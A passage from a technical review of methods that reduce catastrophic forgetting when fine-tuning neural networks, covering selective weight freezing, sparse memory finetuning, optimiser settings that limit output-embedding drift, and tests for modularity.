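To test drift-value, Aguilar trained language models on 150 facts about invented entities, such as an entity's founding year, with four phrasings of each fact. A fact counted as learned if the model ranked the right answer above nine others on a differently worded question. Aguilar measured retention as the lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests covering everyday situations and school science, where guessing would score about 0.25.

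The main tests used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and froze 35.2% of the weights in each feed-forward matrix. This figure is Aguilar's estimate of the share of feed-forward weights that rounding would leave unchanged in ordinary training with the 16-bit format bf16. For weights of 0.03125 or more, neighbouring bf16 numbers are at least 0.00024 apart, so rounding discards an update of 0.0001, which is less than half that gap. The main tests instead rounded up or down at random, which preserves small updates on average, so that only the chosen method determined which weights stayed fixed.

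| What was frozen | Retention | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.263 | 98.8% |
| Attention | 0.356 | 99.0% |
| Attention and random feed-forward weights | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| Attention and the highest Wanda scores | 0.458 | 98.7% |
| Attention and the highest drift-values | 0.502 | 99.0% |
| Attention and the highest Fisher scores | 0.511 | 98.9% |

The model scored 0.577 before training. Freezing attention and randomly chosen weights recovered about half of the score lost to full fine-tuning, and choosing the weights by drift-value instead recovered about half of what remained. Drift-value beat the random choice in all nine repeats.

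Drift-value and Fisher information performed too similarly to separate on any of the six models tested. After 160 passes through the facts instead of 40, drift-value led by 0.043 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but not in the other three settings. Recalculating the Fisher scores every 20 passes closed that gap. Drift-value is therefore mainly a way to get a similar result with less computation.

The Fisher calculation combined the gradients from all the tokens in a prompt before squaring them, a shortcut similar to the one van de Ven criticised. Squaring the gradients token by token gave almost the same retention, so the shortcut probably didn't worsen Fisher's results here.

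Choosing whole neurons worked less well. With 40% of feed-forward neurons frozen and the residual stream open, cores chosen by removal-value, by DEFT and at random retained similar amounts. In some runs with ordinary rounding, however, removal-value cores retained 0.04 to 0.07 more than random ones.

Halving the learning rate also raised retention under full fine-tuning from 0.263 to 0.405, and the model still learned 99% of the facts. Freezing attention at the lower rate brought retention to about 0.489, close to what drift-value had achieved at the higher rate. Aguilar chose the higher rate to put old skills under stress. An engineer who can use a lower rate has less to gain from choosing weights carefully.

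Rounding also affected retention. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, drift-value kept 0.524 with random rounding and 0.625 with ordinary rounding, while the model learned 98.9% of the facts both times. That difference of 0.101 is larger than the 0.078 gained by choosing weights by drift-value instead of at random. Studies that compare freezing methods in different number formats could easily mistake an effect of rounding for an effect of the method.

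### How much there is to save

The benefit of drift-value depended on how much retention the model had still lost after attention was frozen. With 35.2% of feed-forward weights frozen, the results for the six models were:

| Model | Before training | Attention frozen | Random weights frozen too | Drift-value used instead of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.449 | 0.297 | 0.328 | 0.398 |
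| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.642 | 0.338 | 0.446 | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.577 | 0.356 | 0.426 | 0.502 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.664 | 0.545 | 0.607 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.659 | 0.307 | 0.407 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.716 | 0.402 | 0.534 | 0.633 |

If $L$ is the loss left after freezing attention and $f$ is the share of feed-forward weights frozen, Aguilar found that

$$\text{gain from random freezing} \approx fL, \qquad \text{extra gain from drift-value} \approx 0.32L$$

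If freezing attention leaves a loss $L$ of ten percentage points, freezing a random 35.2% of feed-forward weights should recover about 3.5 points, and choosing them by drift-value should recover another 3.2, or 0.32 of $L$. That factor comes from five combinations of model and training settings and depends mostly on one model. Across all fifteen combinations, the extra gain ranged from 0.20 to 0.46 of $L$. The rule is accurate enough for an engineer to judge whether selection is worth trying, since there is little to recover when $L$ is small.

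The same pattern appeared in a vision transformer. Aguilar taught DINOv3, an image model, to recognise objects from 3D point clouds, using ten times the standard learning rate. Full fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on ordinary images from 72.8% to 2.5%. Accuracy was 9.7% with attention frozen, 18.7% with randomly chosen feed-forward weights frozen as well, and 44.0% when those feed-forward weights were chosen by drift-value instead. All these versions learned to recognise 87% to 89% of the point clouds.

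At three times the standard rate, the loss was only 7.4 points with attention frozen. Drift-value scored 0.9 points higher than random selection, a difference within the noise.

DEFT's cuts to feed-forward connections barely helped in this model. A DEFT core kept 4.4% accuracy on images with the cuts and 3.0% without them. This is the clearest evidence that the residual stream prevents the cuts from isolating the core, although the high learning rate again left both scores very low. Freezing the original network and adding 10% more feed-forward neurons worked far better, keeping 72.5% accuracy on images and reaching 86.8% on point clouds. If a slightly larger model is acceptable, adding neurons looks safer than choosing which old ones to overwrite.

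### Freezing feed-forward neurons and training attention

Liao, Lv and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite choice in *AWARe*. They froze all the feed-forward blocks of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They trained three of the four attention matrices in each layer and the component that passes image information to the language model.

Within these trainable parts, AWARe freezes the 30% of output channels (the individual numbers a weight matrix produces) with the largest activations on a sample of old data. For each example, it divides a channel's activation by the overall size of all the activations at that point, so that a few examples with very large activations don't dominate. A channel counts as "major" if it is strongly active, regardless of what the outgoing weights do with its signal.

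After learning to answer questions about diagrams, the model kept 98.4% of its original performance on four older tasks, compared with 73.3% for LoRA. When Liao and colleagues froze a random 30% of channels, average accuracy on the old tasks fell from 61.1% to 49.9%, whereas choosing the channels by activation kept it at 60.1%.

Most of this protection may come from very few channels. Freezing only the most active 1% kept the average at 58.4%, well above the result of freezing a random 30%. The comparison doesn't include a run with all the channels trainable, so it is hard to say how much the 1% contributed.

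Training the feed-forward blocks reduced old-task accuracy to below 30%, even with AWARe's protection. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) offers one explanation, attributing much of the forgetting to a shift in the kinds of output a model gives. Feed-forward layers affect the output most directly, so training them on a narrow task can push the model towards that task's style of answer. Some apparently lost skills returned after training on a task with more varied answers, without any old examples, so they had evidently been hidden rather than erased.

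This contradicts Guarded Freezing less directly than it seems to. Aguilar taught models new facts, while Liao and colleagues taught them to answer a new type of visual question, and the two may depend on different parts of a model. AWARe also trains only about 17.5% of the weights in each transformer block, while Guarded Freezing leaves nearly two thirds of the feed-forward weights trainable. A fair comparison would use the same model, new task and number of trainable weights for both methods.

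The inputs to AWARe's frozen feed-forward neurons can also drift, because the attention layers that feed them keep changing. AWARe's high retention shows that this drift does little harm if it is small enough.

The losses can still build up over several tasks. When Liao and colleagues trained the model on five subjects in turn, its score on medical images fell from 59.4% just after it learned them to 47.0% at the end. Most of that drop came during the last subject, finance.

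### Training the neurons that the new task already uses

DEFT and AWARe look for the parts that matter to old tasks and freeze them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning*, instead train the feed-forward neurons that the new task already uses and freeze the rest. They select those whose activation is positive and steady across the new examples, with a standard deviation below a tenth of the mean. These made up between 1% and 17% of neurons, depending on the model and task.

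On school mathematics problems, training the selected neurons in Qwen2.5-7B gave 87.6% accuracy and an average of 67.3% on three general tests. Training randomly chosen neurons gave 62.2% and 63.3%, so the model learned much less and forgot more than it did with the selected neurons. Full fine-tuning gave 84.9% and 58.1%.

A neuron that the new task uses steadily could also serve old tasks, so overwriting it would affect them. The full method therefore adds a penalty late in training. Wu and colleagues record the original model's average activations on the new task's examples, then penalise the squared distance between that average and the activations on each example. In a test that trained the whole model, the penalty reduced changes in the neurons outside the selected set by 11% to 33%. That test doesn't show how far the inputs to frozen neurons drift when only the selected neurons train.

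The penalty pushes rarely active neurons towards a constant low output. Suppose a neuron originally outputs 10 on one example in a hundred and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.1. Even if its behaviour stays exactly the same, the penalty is (10 − 0.1)², or about 98, on the one example where the neuron is needed. The penalty also uses only the new task's data, so it does not directly protect the neuron's output on inputs that require an unrelated old skill.

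### Did any of the tests measure rare skills?

All three methods faced a random-selection control, but only Aguilar tested whether a lower learning rate would do the same job.

| Method | Random selection | Full fine-tuning at a lower rate | Closest check on a rare skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded Freezing | yes | yes, for VGG-8 and two language models | worst score on three common tests |
| AWARe | yes | not reported | separate scores on common tasks |
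| Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning | yes | not reported | college-level mathematics and statistics |

Reporting the worst of three scores is better than averaging them, because averaging makes a collapse on one test look smaller. But each of Aguilar's tests used only 200 questions per repeat. A skill needed for 1% of the questions would affect about two of them, so losing it completely would lower the score by roughly one point. The invented facts could provide a better test. A model could learn one set as its rare old knowledge, then learn a second set while the researcher tracks recall of the first.

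Wu and colleagues came closest to testing a narrow skill. After full fine-tuning on school mathematics, their models' scores on elementary mathematics stayed stable, while scores on college mathematics and statistics fell by an average of 7 to 9 points, depending on the model. Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning limited the drop to 1.8 points. College mathematics is harder than school mathematics and probably rarer in ordinary use, so we can't tell from this test whether difficulty or rarity explains the drop. Wang and Bagci's results suggest that fragile skills tend to fail first under any kind of damage.

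Another of their results shows how easily a change in answering habits can look like lost knowledge. After full fine-tuning on biomedical instructions, scores on college biology fell by 50.7 points, and the models chose option B 71.5% of the time, up from 23.9%. A model that answers "B" this often may still know the biology. Aguilar avoided this particular problem by comparing the probabilities of the answers' full text instead of their letters. Any test of a rare skill needs a similar check before a low score can count as evidence that training overwrote the neurons behind that skill.

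## Choosing what to update by comparing old and new usage

Guarded Freezing and AWARe choose parts using old data, and Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning chooses them using new data. Two recent lines of work instead compare how the network is used on old and new data. One stores new facts in memory slots that the model seldom reads when processing ordinary text. The other traces much of a language model's forgetting to the weights for words that seldom appear in the new text. As with hot and cold neurons, "major" here means frequently used, but which parts are major now depends on whether usage is measured on the old or the new data.

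### Memory layers and the TF-IDF rule

In an ordinary feed-forward block, every token passes through the same weights, so changing them for one input can affect all the others. A memory layer replaces the block with a large table of slots and reads only a few of them for each token. Every slot has a key and a value, both lists of numbers. The layer turns the token's representation into a query, finds the keys that match it best, and takes a weighted average of their values. A slot that the layer doesn't read for a token has no effect on the output for that token and receives no gradient from it.

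Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, put a table of a million slots into the middle of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each token, the model makes four lookups of 32 slots, so it reads at most 128.

Training every slot that the new examples read still caused forgetting. Some of those slots probably do general jobs, such as helping with grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore ranked the slots with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a formula that search engines use to find the words that set a document apart. A word scores highly if it is frequent in one document and rare in the rest. For slot $i$, the score is

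$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch of training examples reads slot $i$. $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $b(i)$ is the number of those that read the slot at least once. The background was 1,000 random batches of web text, chosen to resemble the model's original training data.

Suppose a new batch makes 1,000 reads, spread over three slots:

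| Slot | Reads in the new batch | Background batches that read it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 × log(1001/1001) = 0 |
| B | 400 | 99 | 0.4 × log(1001/100) = 0.92 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0.1 × log(1001/1) = 0.69 |

Slot A is used most, but all the background text uses it too, so its score is zero. If training may change only one slot, it changes B. Tokens still read all three slots, and the rest of the model stays frozen.

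### Learning a thousand facts

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, one at a time. They filled each batch with paraphrases of a single fact and updated the 500 slots with the highest scores. They measured forgetting on Natural Questions, a different set of factual questions, and scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones.

The score on Natural Questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory updates, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. When the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, with the sparse method this time updating 10,000 slots per batch, all three methods scored about the same on questions about the passages. The sparse updates again caused much less forgetting.

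The choice of optimiser explains part of the gap. The sparse method used plain gradient descent (SGD), while the main results for the other two used AdamW, a version of Adam. With SGD, LoRA scored 0.58 on the new facts. Its score on Natural Questions was 0.09, about a third lower than the 0.14 in runs whose learning rate was too low to teach the model much. LoRA also learned less than the sparse method, which scored above 0.7 on the new facts. Lin and colleagues report that sparse updates still caused less forgetting when every method used AdamW.

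They also tested ranking slots only by their reads in the new batch. With 500 slots, this gave similar learning but more forgetting, and with 50 slots the model learned less and forgot more. Forgetting also rose significantly when they used the TriviaQA questions as the background text, because the scores no longer reflected which slots were needed for other text. They did not test choosing at random among the slots read in each batch.

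A fact seems to occupy few slots. Lin and colleagues typically found 100 to 500 slots that the model read both when processing every paraphrase of a fact and when answering the question about it. For the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, they found 169, and updating 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

### How the rule treats rare old skills

The score counts how many background batches read a slot, but not how much the model depends on it. The logarithm is 6.2 for a slot read by one background batch in 1,000 and 6.9 for a slot read by none of them, so rare old use gives a slot very little protection. As with Fisher information, the sample of background batches may also miss a rare skill.

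However, training can change a slot only if the model also reads it while processing the new data. This makes the rule safer than Allred and Roy's, which overwrites the neurons that have fired least. A slot for an obscure medical fact can go unread for years without changing, but training could overwrite it if the new facts are also about medicine.

Lin and colleagues recognise a version of this problem and suggest that fully preserving question answering might require giving more weight to slots that old questions use, even if only a few questions use them.

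The background counts also stay fixed during training, so the method doesn't treat facts learned in earlier rounds as old knowledge. An engineer could add the reads for those facts to the background counts after each round, but would then need to store the updated counts.

### Smaller gains in later tests

The later tests of sparse memory are less impressive. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward blocks with memory layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that had been trained without such layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general conversations to repair it.

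They also proposed ranking slots by KL divergence, which compares a slot's share of reads in the new batch with its share in background text. TF-IDF preserved performance on Natural Questions better when the model was learning from TriviaQA, but the KL rule was more stable on another set of questions.

In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, the same team (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) ran a fuller comparison on four-option medical exam questions. They tried two versions, one that replaced the old feed-forward blocks and one that kept them and added a memory layer alongside. They measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on TriviaQA.

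| Method | Medical questions (new) | Perplexity (lower is better) | TriviaQA (old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory added, KL rule | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Memory added, TF-IDF rule | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| Memory replaces old blocks, TF-IDF rule | 35.5% | 16.5 | 20.7% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

With TF-IDF and the old blocks in place, the model learned and forgot almost nothing. Letting training adjust the strength of the memory layers raised its medical score to 36.9%, with a TriviaQA score of 24.5%. The KL rule reached the same medical score without this change. LoRA and full fine-tuning learned about twice as much, so it would be fairer to measure their forgetting when their medical scores reach 36.9%. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of sparse updates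 and of the general training that prepared the memory layers.

In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) tested a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose built-in memory has 320 million rows. Each token reads 16 of them, and the last two or three tokens determine which ones. Wu taught the model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, and trained every row that the new examples read, without a TF-IDF filter.

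Training on all seven languages changed only 0.21% of the rows in total. The model still solved every programming problem it had solved before, and its score on 128 mathematics problems fell from 71 to 68. With a single LoRA adapter trained on all seven languages in turn, the mathematics score fell to 32, although many of the lost answers were in a format that the marking program could not read.

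But the memory learned difficult languages poorly. It got 13 of 64 words right in Northern Sami, compared with 32 for the LoRA adapter. Training on later languages also raised the average loss on earlier ones, by 0.305 with memory updates and 0.300 with the shared adapter. Training a fresh adapter for each language and merging it into the model limited the rise to 0.157.

Wu attributes the interference to rows that several languages share, including those for the fixed wording of the prompts. A TF-IDF filter might leave these rows unchanged, but only if the background contained the same prompts. *EngramEdit* (2026) applies a softer form of the idea to a similar memory, penalising edits partly according to how often a phrase occurs in Wikipedia. It also stores a separate update for each exact phrase, so phrases that share a row don't overwrite each other.

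### Why the rows for absent words drift

Memory slots don't change if new data doesn't read them, but the output embeddings of a language model behave differently. These embeddings are the weights of the last layer, with one row $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by its final representation of the text, $h$, to get a score for that token. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

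Because the probabilities compete, raising one lowers the others. If the correct next token is $y$, the gradient for row $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h$$

where $p_t$ is the probability given to token $t$, and $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Training moves the correct token's row towards $h$ and every other row away from it. If the new text is in Korean, the row for an English word such as "harvest" may get thousands of small pushes away and none back.

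With plain gradient descent, these pushes would hardly matter. If the model gives "harvest" a probability of 0.00001 and the correct token a probability of 0.5, the correct token's row moves 50,000 times as far. Adam removes most of this difference. For a learning rate $\eta$, its step is

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ is a running average of its square. If the gradient is the same at every step, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ have the same size, so their ratio has size 1 and the weight moves by almost the full learning rate, however small the gradient is. Gradients that keep changing sign average out in $m$, but the gradients for absent words mostly point the same way.

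The constant $\epsilon$, usually 0.00000001, prevents division by zero. It also acts as a brake when $\sqrt{v}$ is small, though at its usual value it brakes very little. For a steady gradient, the share of the full step that remains is $\sqrt{v}/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$:

| Size of a steady gradient | Step with ε = 0.00000001 | Step with ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000004 (typical of output embeddings) | 80% | 0.04% |
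| 0.00002 (typical of the middle layers) | 99.95% | 17% |

Earlier researchers had described parts of this mechanism. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) presents a method that reduces the gradients pushing rare tokens' embeddings away from the contexts of other words. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025), Stollenwerk argues that Adam's scaling distorts word embeddings and proposes a modified optimiser.

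Tokens that appear occasionally have a related problem. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, analyses RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of gradients. When a rare token appears, its large gradient also raises $v$, which shrinks the upward step. As $v$ decays during the wait for the next appearance, the small downward steps grow. If the token appears at regular, widely spaced intervals, its probability settles at a fraction of its true frequency:

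$$\frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}, \qquad \kappa = N(1-\beta_2)$$

$N$ is the number of steps between appearances, and $\beta_2$ sets how slowly $v$ changes. For a token that appears every 100 steps, the fraction is about 22% with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 97.5% with $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Lowering the learning rate doesn't change this fraction. Kar confirmed the bias in a small language model with artificial data, but notes that its importance in large models is unknown. With millions of tokens per batch, the bias would affect only extremely rare tokens, but fine-tuning often uses much smaller batches.

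### Freezing one part at a time

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) tested whether the drift of output embeddings causes forgetting. They trained six models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean text, without replaying old data, and measured how much the loss rose on English and code. They then repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time, grouping the weights by their location and the size of $\sqrt{v}$.

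Freezing the output embeddings with the smallest $\sqrt{v}$ removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of the models, without reducing what they learned about Korean. Freezing low-$\sqrt{v}$ weights in the input embeddings or middle layers made almost no difference. Freezing as many weights in the middle layers as in the output embeddings removed only 0.4% to 12.3% of the forgetting. The sixth model, Pythia-160M, became unstable at the chosen learning rate but showed the usual pattern at a lower one.

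Some of the forgetting happens outside the output embeddings. In some models, freezing the middle-layer weights with larger $\sqrt{v}$ removed more of it than freezing the output embeddings did. In TinyLlama, for example, it removed 57%, compared with 37% for the output embeddings, but the model learned 13.5% less Korean. Freezing the output embeddings did not reduce how much Korean the models learned.

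The new text also has to lack much of the old vocabulary. Han and colleagues measured the share of the old text made up of tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in each new corpus. For Pythia-410M, this share was 34% with mathematics, 56% with code and 63% with Korean, and the loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The larger rise for Korean is partly due to a higher learning rate, since training on code at that rate also raised the loss more, by 0.32.

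A comparison of two instruction datasets also supports this. Braking the output embeddings removed 6% to 15% of the forgetting when models trained on Alpaca, which is in English, and 30% to 43% when they trained on KoAlpaca, its Korean counterpart.

### The one-line fix

To slow unwanted updates, Han and colleagues raised one optimiser setting, $\epsilon$, from 0.00000001 to 0.0001 for the output embeddings and left it unchanged elsewhere. This requires no old data or extra computation. Rows for words absent from the new data almost stop changing, while rows with larger gradients can still change.

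| Model trained on Korean | Rise in old loss, usual ε | Rise in old loss, raised ε | Forgetting removed | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% | +10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% | +5.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% | +0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% | +2.2% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% | +1.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% | +0.8% |
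| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% | +1.1% |

The result for Pythia-410M is less reliable than it looks. With six training runs instead of three, the fix removed 32.7% of the forgetting and the model learned 7% less. Pythia-160M is missing because the fix failed at the learning rate at which it learned the most Korean. At a tenth of that rate, the fix removed at least 73% of the forgetting.

Lowering the learning rate is again a strong alternative. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, cutting the rate to about a third alone reduced the rise in old loss from 0.629 to 0.137, but the model learned 15% less Korean. Raising $\epsilon$ at the original rate reduced the rise to 0.202 and slightly improved learning. Doing both reduced the rise to 0.042, but learning stayed at the lower level.

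The exact method of limiting the updates matters little. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, freezing the rows of tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new text removed 71% of the forgetting, and raising $\epsilon$ removed 70%. In a separate set of runs, cutting the learning rate of the embeddings to a tenth removed 68%, also with no loss of learning.

Choosing which rows to freeze helped learning more than it reduced forgetting. In a test that mixed in 1% old data, freezing a random 96.6% of the rows removed 66% of the forgetting, while freezing the same number of rows for rarely seen tokens removed 68%. The results were close because freezing nearly every row protects most of the vulnerable ones, even when the choice is random. But the random choice reduced learning by 4.4%, compared with 0.2% when the frozen rows were those for rarely seen tokens.

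The output embeddings also help explain why LoRA often forgets less than full fine-tuning, because LoRA normally leaves them frozen. When Han and colleagues trained them as well in Qwen2.5-0.5B, at LoRA's high learning rate, forgetting rose 23-fold. Raising $\epsilon$ removed 91% of this forgetting. However, drift in the output embeddings cannot explain the 71% loss under LoRA in Lin and colleagues' experiment, because they applied LoRA only to the attention and feed-forward weights.

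### Why repairing the rows afterwards fails

Han and colleagues found that trying to undo the rows' drift after training did little to reverse forgetting. The rows of absent tokens had moved largely in one shared direction, which accounted for 66% to 81% of their squared movement in the Korean runs. Subtracting part of this shared drift recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting in three models. Subtracting all of it left forgetting about the same and made the models worse at Korean.

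Removing the rest of the movement while keeping the shared drift made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. Han and colleagues conclude that, as the rows drifted, training also made smaller adjustments that compensated for the drift and protected old skills. Moving the rows back would then leave these adjustments with no drift to compensate for. This is plausible, but they could not determine whether the middle layers had adjusted as well.

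Moving all the weights part of the way back towards their old values reduces forgetting but also loses some of the new learning. In a run with 1% old data, averaging the old and new weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B equally reversed 81% of the forgetting but lost 30% of the learning.

### Whose usage is rare?

Rarely used parts are good ones to update in sparse memory fine-tuning, but in the output embeddings they are where damage concentrates. These findings are compatible because the memory slots are rarely used on old text and heavily used on the new data, while the embedding rows that drift belong to tokens that are needed for old text but seldom appear in the new data.

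| Use by old data | Use by new data | Example | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Frequent | memory slots that help with grammar | protect |
| Rare | Frequent | slots that a new fact reads | update |
| Frequent | Rare | output rows for English words during Korean training | freeze |
| Rare | Rare | weights for an obscure English word | freeze |

*SAME* (2026) applies the rule in the third row of the table to whole experts in a mixture-of-experts model. During each new task, it freezes experts that were important to earlier tasks but that the new task uses little.

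The last row matters most for rare skills, and the outcome there depends heavily on the layer's design. A memory slot that neither old nor new data reads does not change. An output row that neither uses still receives a gradient from every new token, and Adam can turn those gradients into large updates. A part that the new data doesn't use is therefore protected only if unused parts receive no gradient.

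Neither study measured rare old skills separately. Han and colleagues' models could be used to test them directly, since a common English word like "the" and a rare one like "harvest" can both be absent from a Korean corpus. Measuring the loss separately for common and rare English words would show whether raising $\epsilon$ protects both. If the rare words still got worse, the damage might be in earlier parts of the model, such as the rare-token neurons, whose weights can still change under the fix.

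## Looking for modules in networks trained in the ordinary way

Choosing what to update would be much easier if training divided a network into modules, with a separate group of units for each kind of behaviour. An engineer could then freeze the groups that carry old skills, whether common or rare, and train the others. Researchers often find such groups in networks whose training did nothing to encourage them, but what they find depends a good deal on the search method.

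### What the modularity score measures

Structural modularity concerns a network's wiring, and the usual measure of it is Q. Researchers treat the network as a graph, with units as nodes and connections as edges, and divide the nodes into groups. Q compares the share of edges inside the groups with the share that random wiring would put there:

$$Q = \sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

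Here $m$ is the number of edges, $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of edge ends attached to the group's nodes.

Suppose a single edge joins two triangles. The graph has seven edges and so fourteen edge ends. Each triangle contains three of the edges and seven of the ends, which gives

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] = 0.357$$

Putting all six nodes into one group gives Q = 0, and swapping the two nodes on the joining edge between the groups gives Q = −0.214. The split into triangles scores higher than both, as it should.

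But a graph without modules can score higher. In a ring of twelve nodes, every node has the same position, so no boundary is more natural than another. Cutting the ring into four arcs of three nodes still gives a Q of 4 × (2/12 − 1/16), or 0.417. A Q score therefore needs a baseline, which is why the tests for scattered rare-token neurons compared those neurons with random ones.

In a neural network, the sizes of the weights usually replace the edge counts, which brings back the problem of arbitrary scaling. For example, in a chain of four nodes with weights of 1, where the second node is a ReLU unit, grouping the first two nodes together and the last two together gives a Q of 0.167. Doubling the ReLU unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight raises Q to 0.316 without changing what the network computes.

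Q also does not measure what the groups do. Béna and Goodman's networks had separately wired modules that did not specialise. Conversely, a group of units in the same feed-forward layer could serve a single skill and still have no edges between them, because units in such a layer are not directly connected to one another.

### Removing a group to see what fails

One way to test for functional modularity is to remove a group of units and check which behaviours fail. If the group is a module, the behaviour assigned to it should get much worse, other behaviours should still work, and removing a random group of the same size should do less damage.

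*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 5,228 neurons linked to grammar, 1.1% of the total, changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word 41.2% of the time. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it about 3.6% of the time. The chosen neurons clearly matter for grammar, but to show that they form a grammar module, a researcher would also have to show that the model can still do other things, such as arithmetic, without them.

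The groups compared in a removal test must be the same size. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) describes removing heads, which are parallel parts of a layer, from Mamba-2, a language model that carries a running state instead of using ordinary attention. Removing one set of heads appeared to have 4.8 to 6.4 times the effect of removing another, but the difference was due to the number of heads removed. A different set, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, had at least as large an effect on one of the behaviours. A removal test can therefore show that a group matters, but not that it is the only group that does.

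### Learning a mask for each subtask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules made of individual weights. They trained a network normally, froze it, and then trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight so that the network performs just one subtask. Each weight $w_i$ has an adjustable number $l_i$ that sets its chance of staying:

$$P(\text{keep } w_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}, \qquad L = L_{\text{subtask}} + \alpha\sum_i l_i$$

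The mask's chance of keeping each weight starts at 0.9. The second term in the loss $L$ pushes this chance down for every weight, so by the end the mask keeps mainly the weights that the subtask needs.

The first experiment tested whether different functions use different weights. A network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the answer, with an extra input to specify the operation. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in between, which suggests some specialisation. When only the addition weights were kept, a feed-forward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably less separate.

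They then asked whether a network reuses weights when a task requires the same function twice. The new task was to add two pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs.

| Weights kept | Feed-forward: pair 1, pair 2 | Recurrent: pair 1, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the mask for pair 1 | 100%, 1% | 100%, 1% |
| All except those in the mask for pair 1 | 20%, 94% | 2%, 100% |

Guessing would give 1%. The networks had learned addition twice, in almost separate sets of weights. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training, so a mask might assemble a subnetwork that the full network never used. The second row matters most because it shows that when the chosen weights were deleted, the network lost its skill on pair 1 but mostly kept it on pair 2.

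Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on whether tasks use the same inputs and outputs than on whether they need the same computation. A network can therefore learn separate copies of the same function for tasks with different inputs and outputs. This protects each copy from changes to the other, but it wastes data because the network has to learn each copy from its own examples. A rare behaviour that needed its own copy of a common function would have few examples to learn it from.

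Another experiment shows how weights for unusual combinations can look unnecessary. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves, with every kind of combination in the training data. They then trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs still appeared in combinations. The masked network did much worse on combinations with "jump". In the recurrent version, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move.

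Image networks also had weights that served a single class. The researchers trained one mask on all ten classes of a set of small photographs and ten more masks that each left out one class. Accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class but very little on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. This is compatible with the shared units that Michaud and colleagues found by pruning, because a unit can have separate weights for different behaviours.

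### Clusters in networks that learn many tasks

Networks trained on many tasks at once have more chances for reuse. In 2019, neuroscientists trained a recurrent network of 256 units on 20 tasks based on animal experiments, such as remembering a direction and pointing to it later. For each task, they scored each unit by how much its activity varied between stimuli, and called the unit "major" if it responded differently to different stimuli. A unit could therefore be active often without being major.

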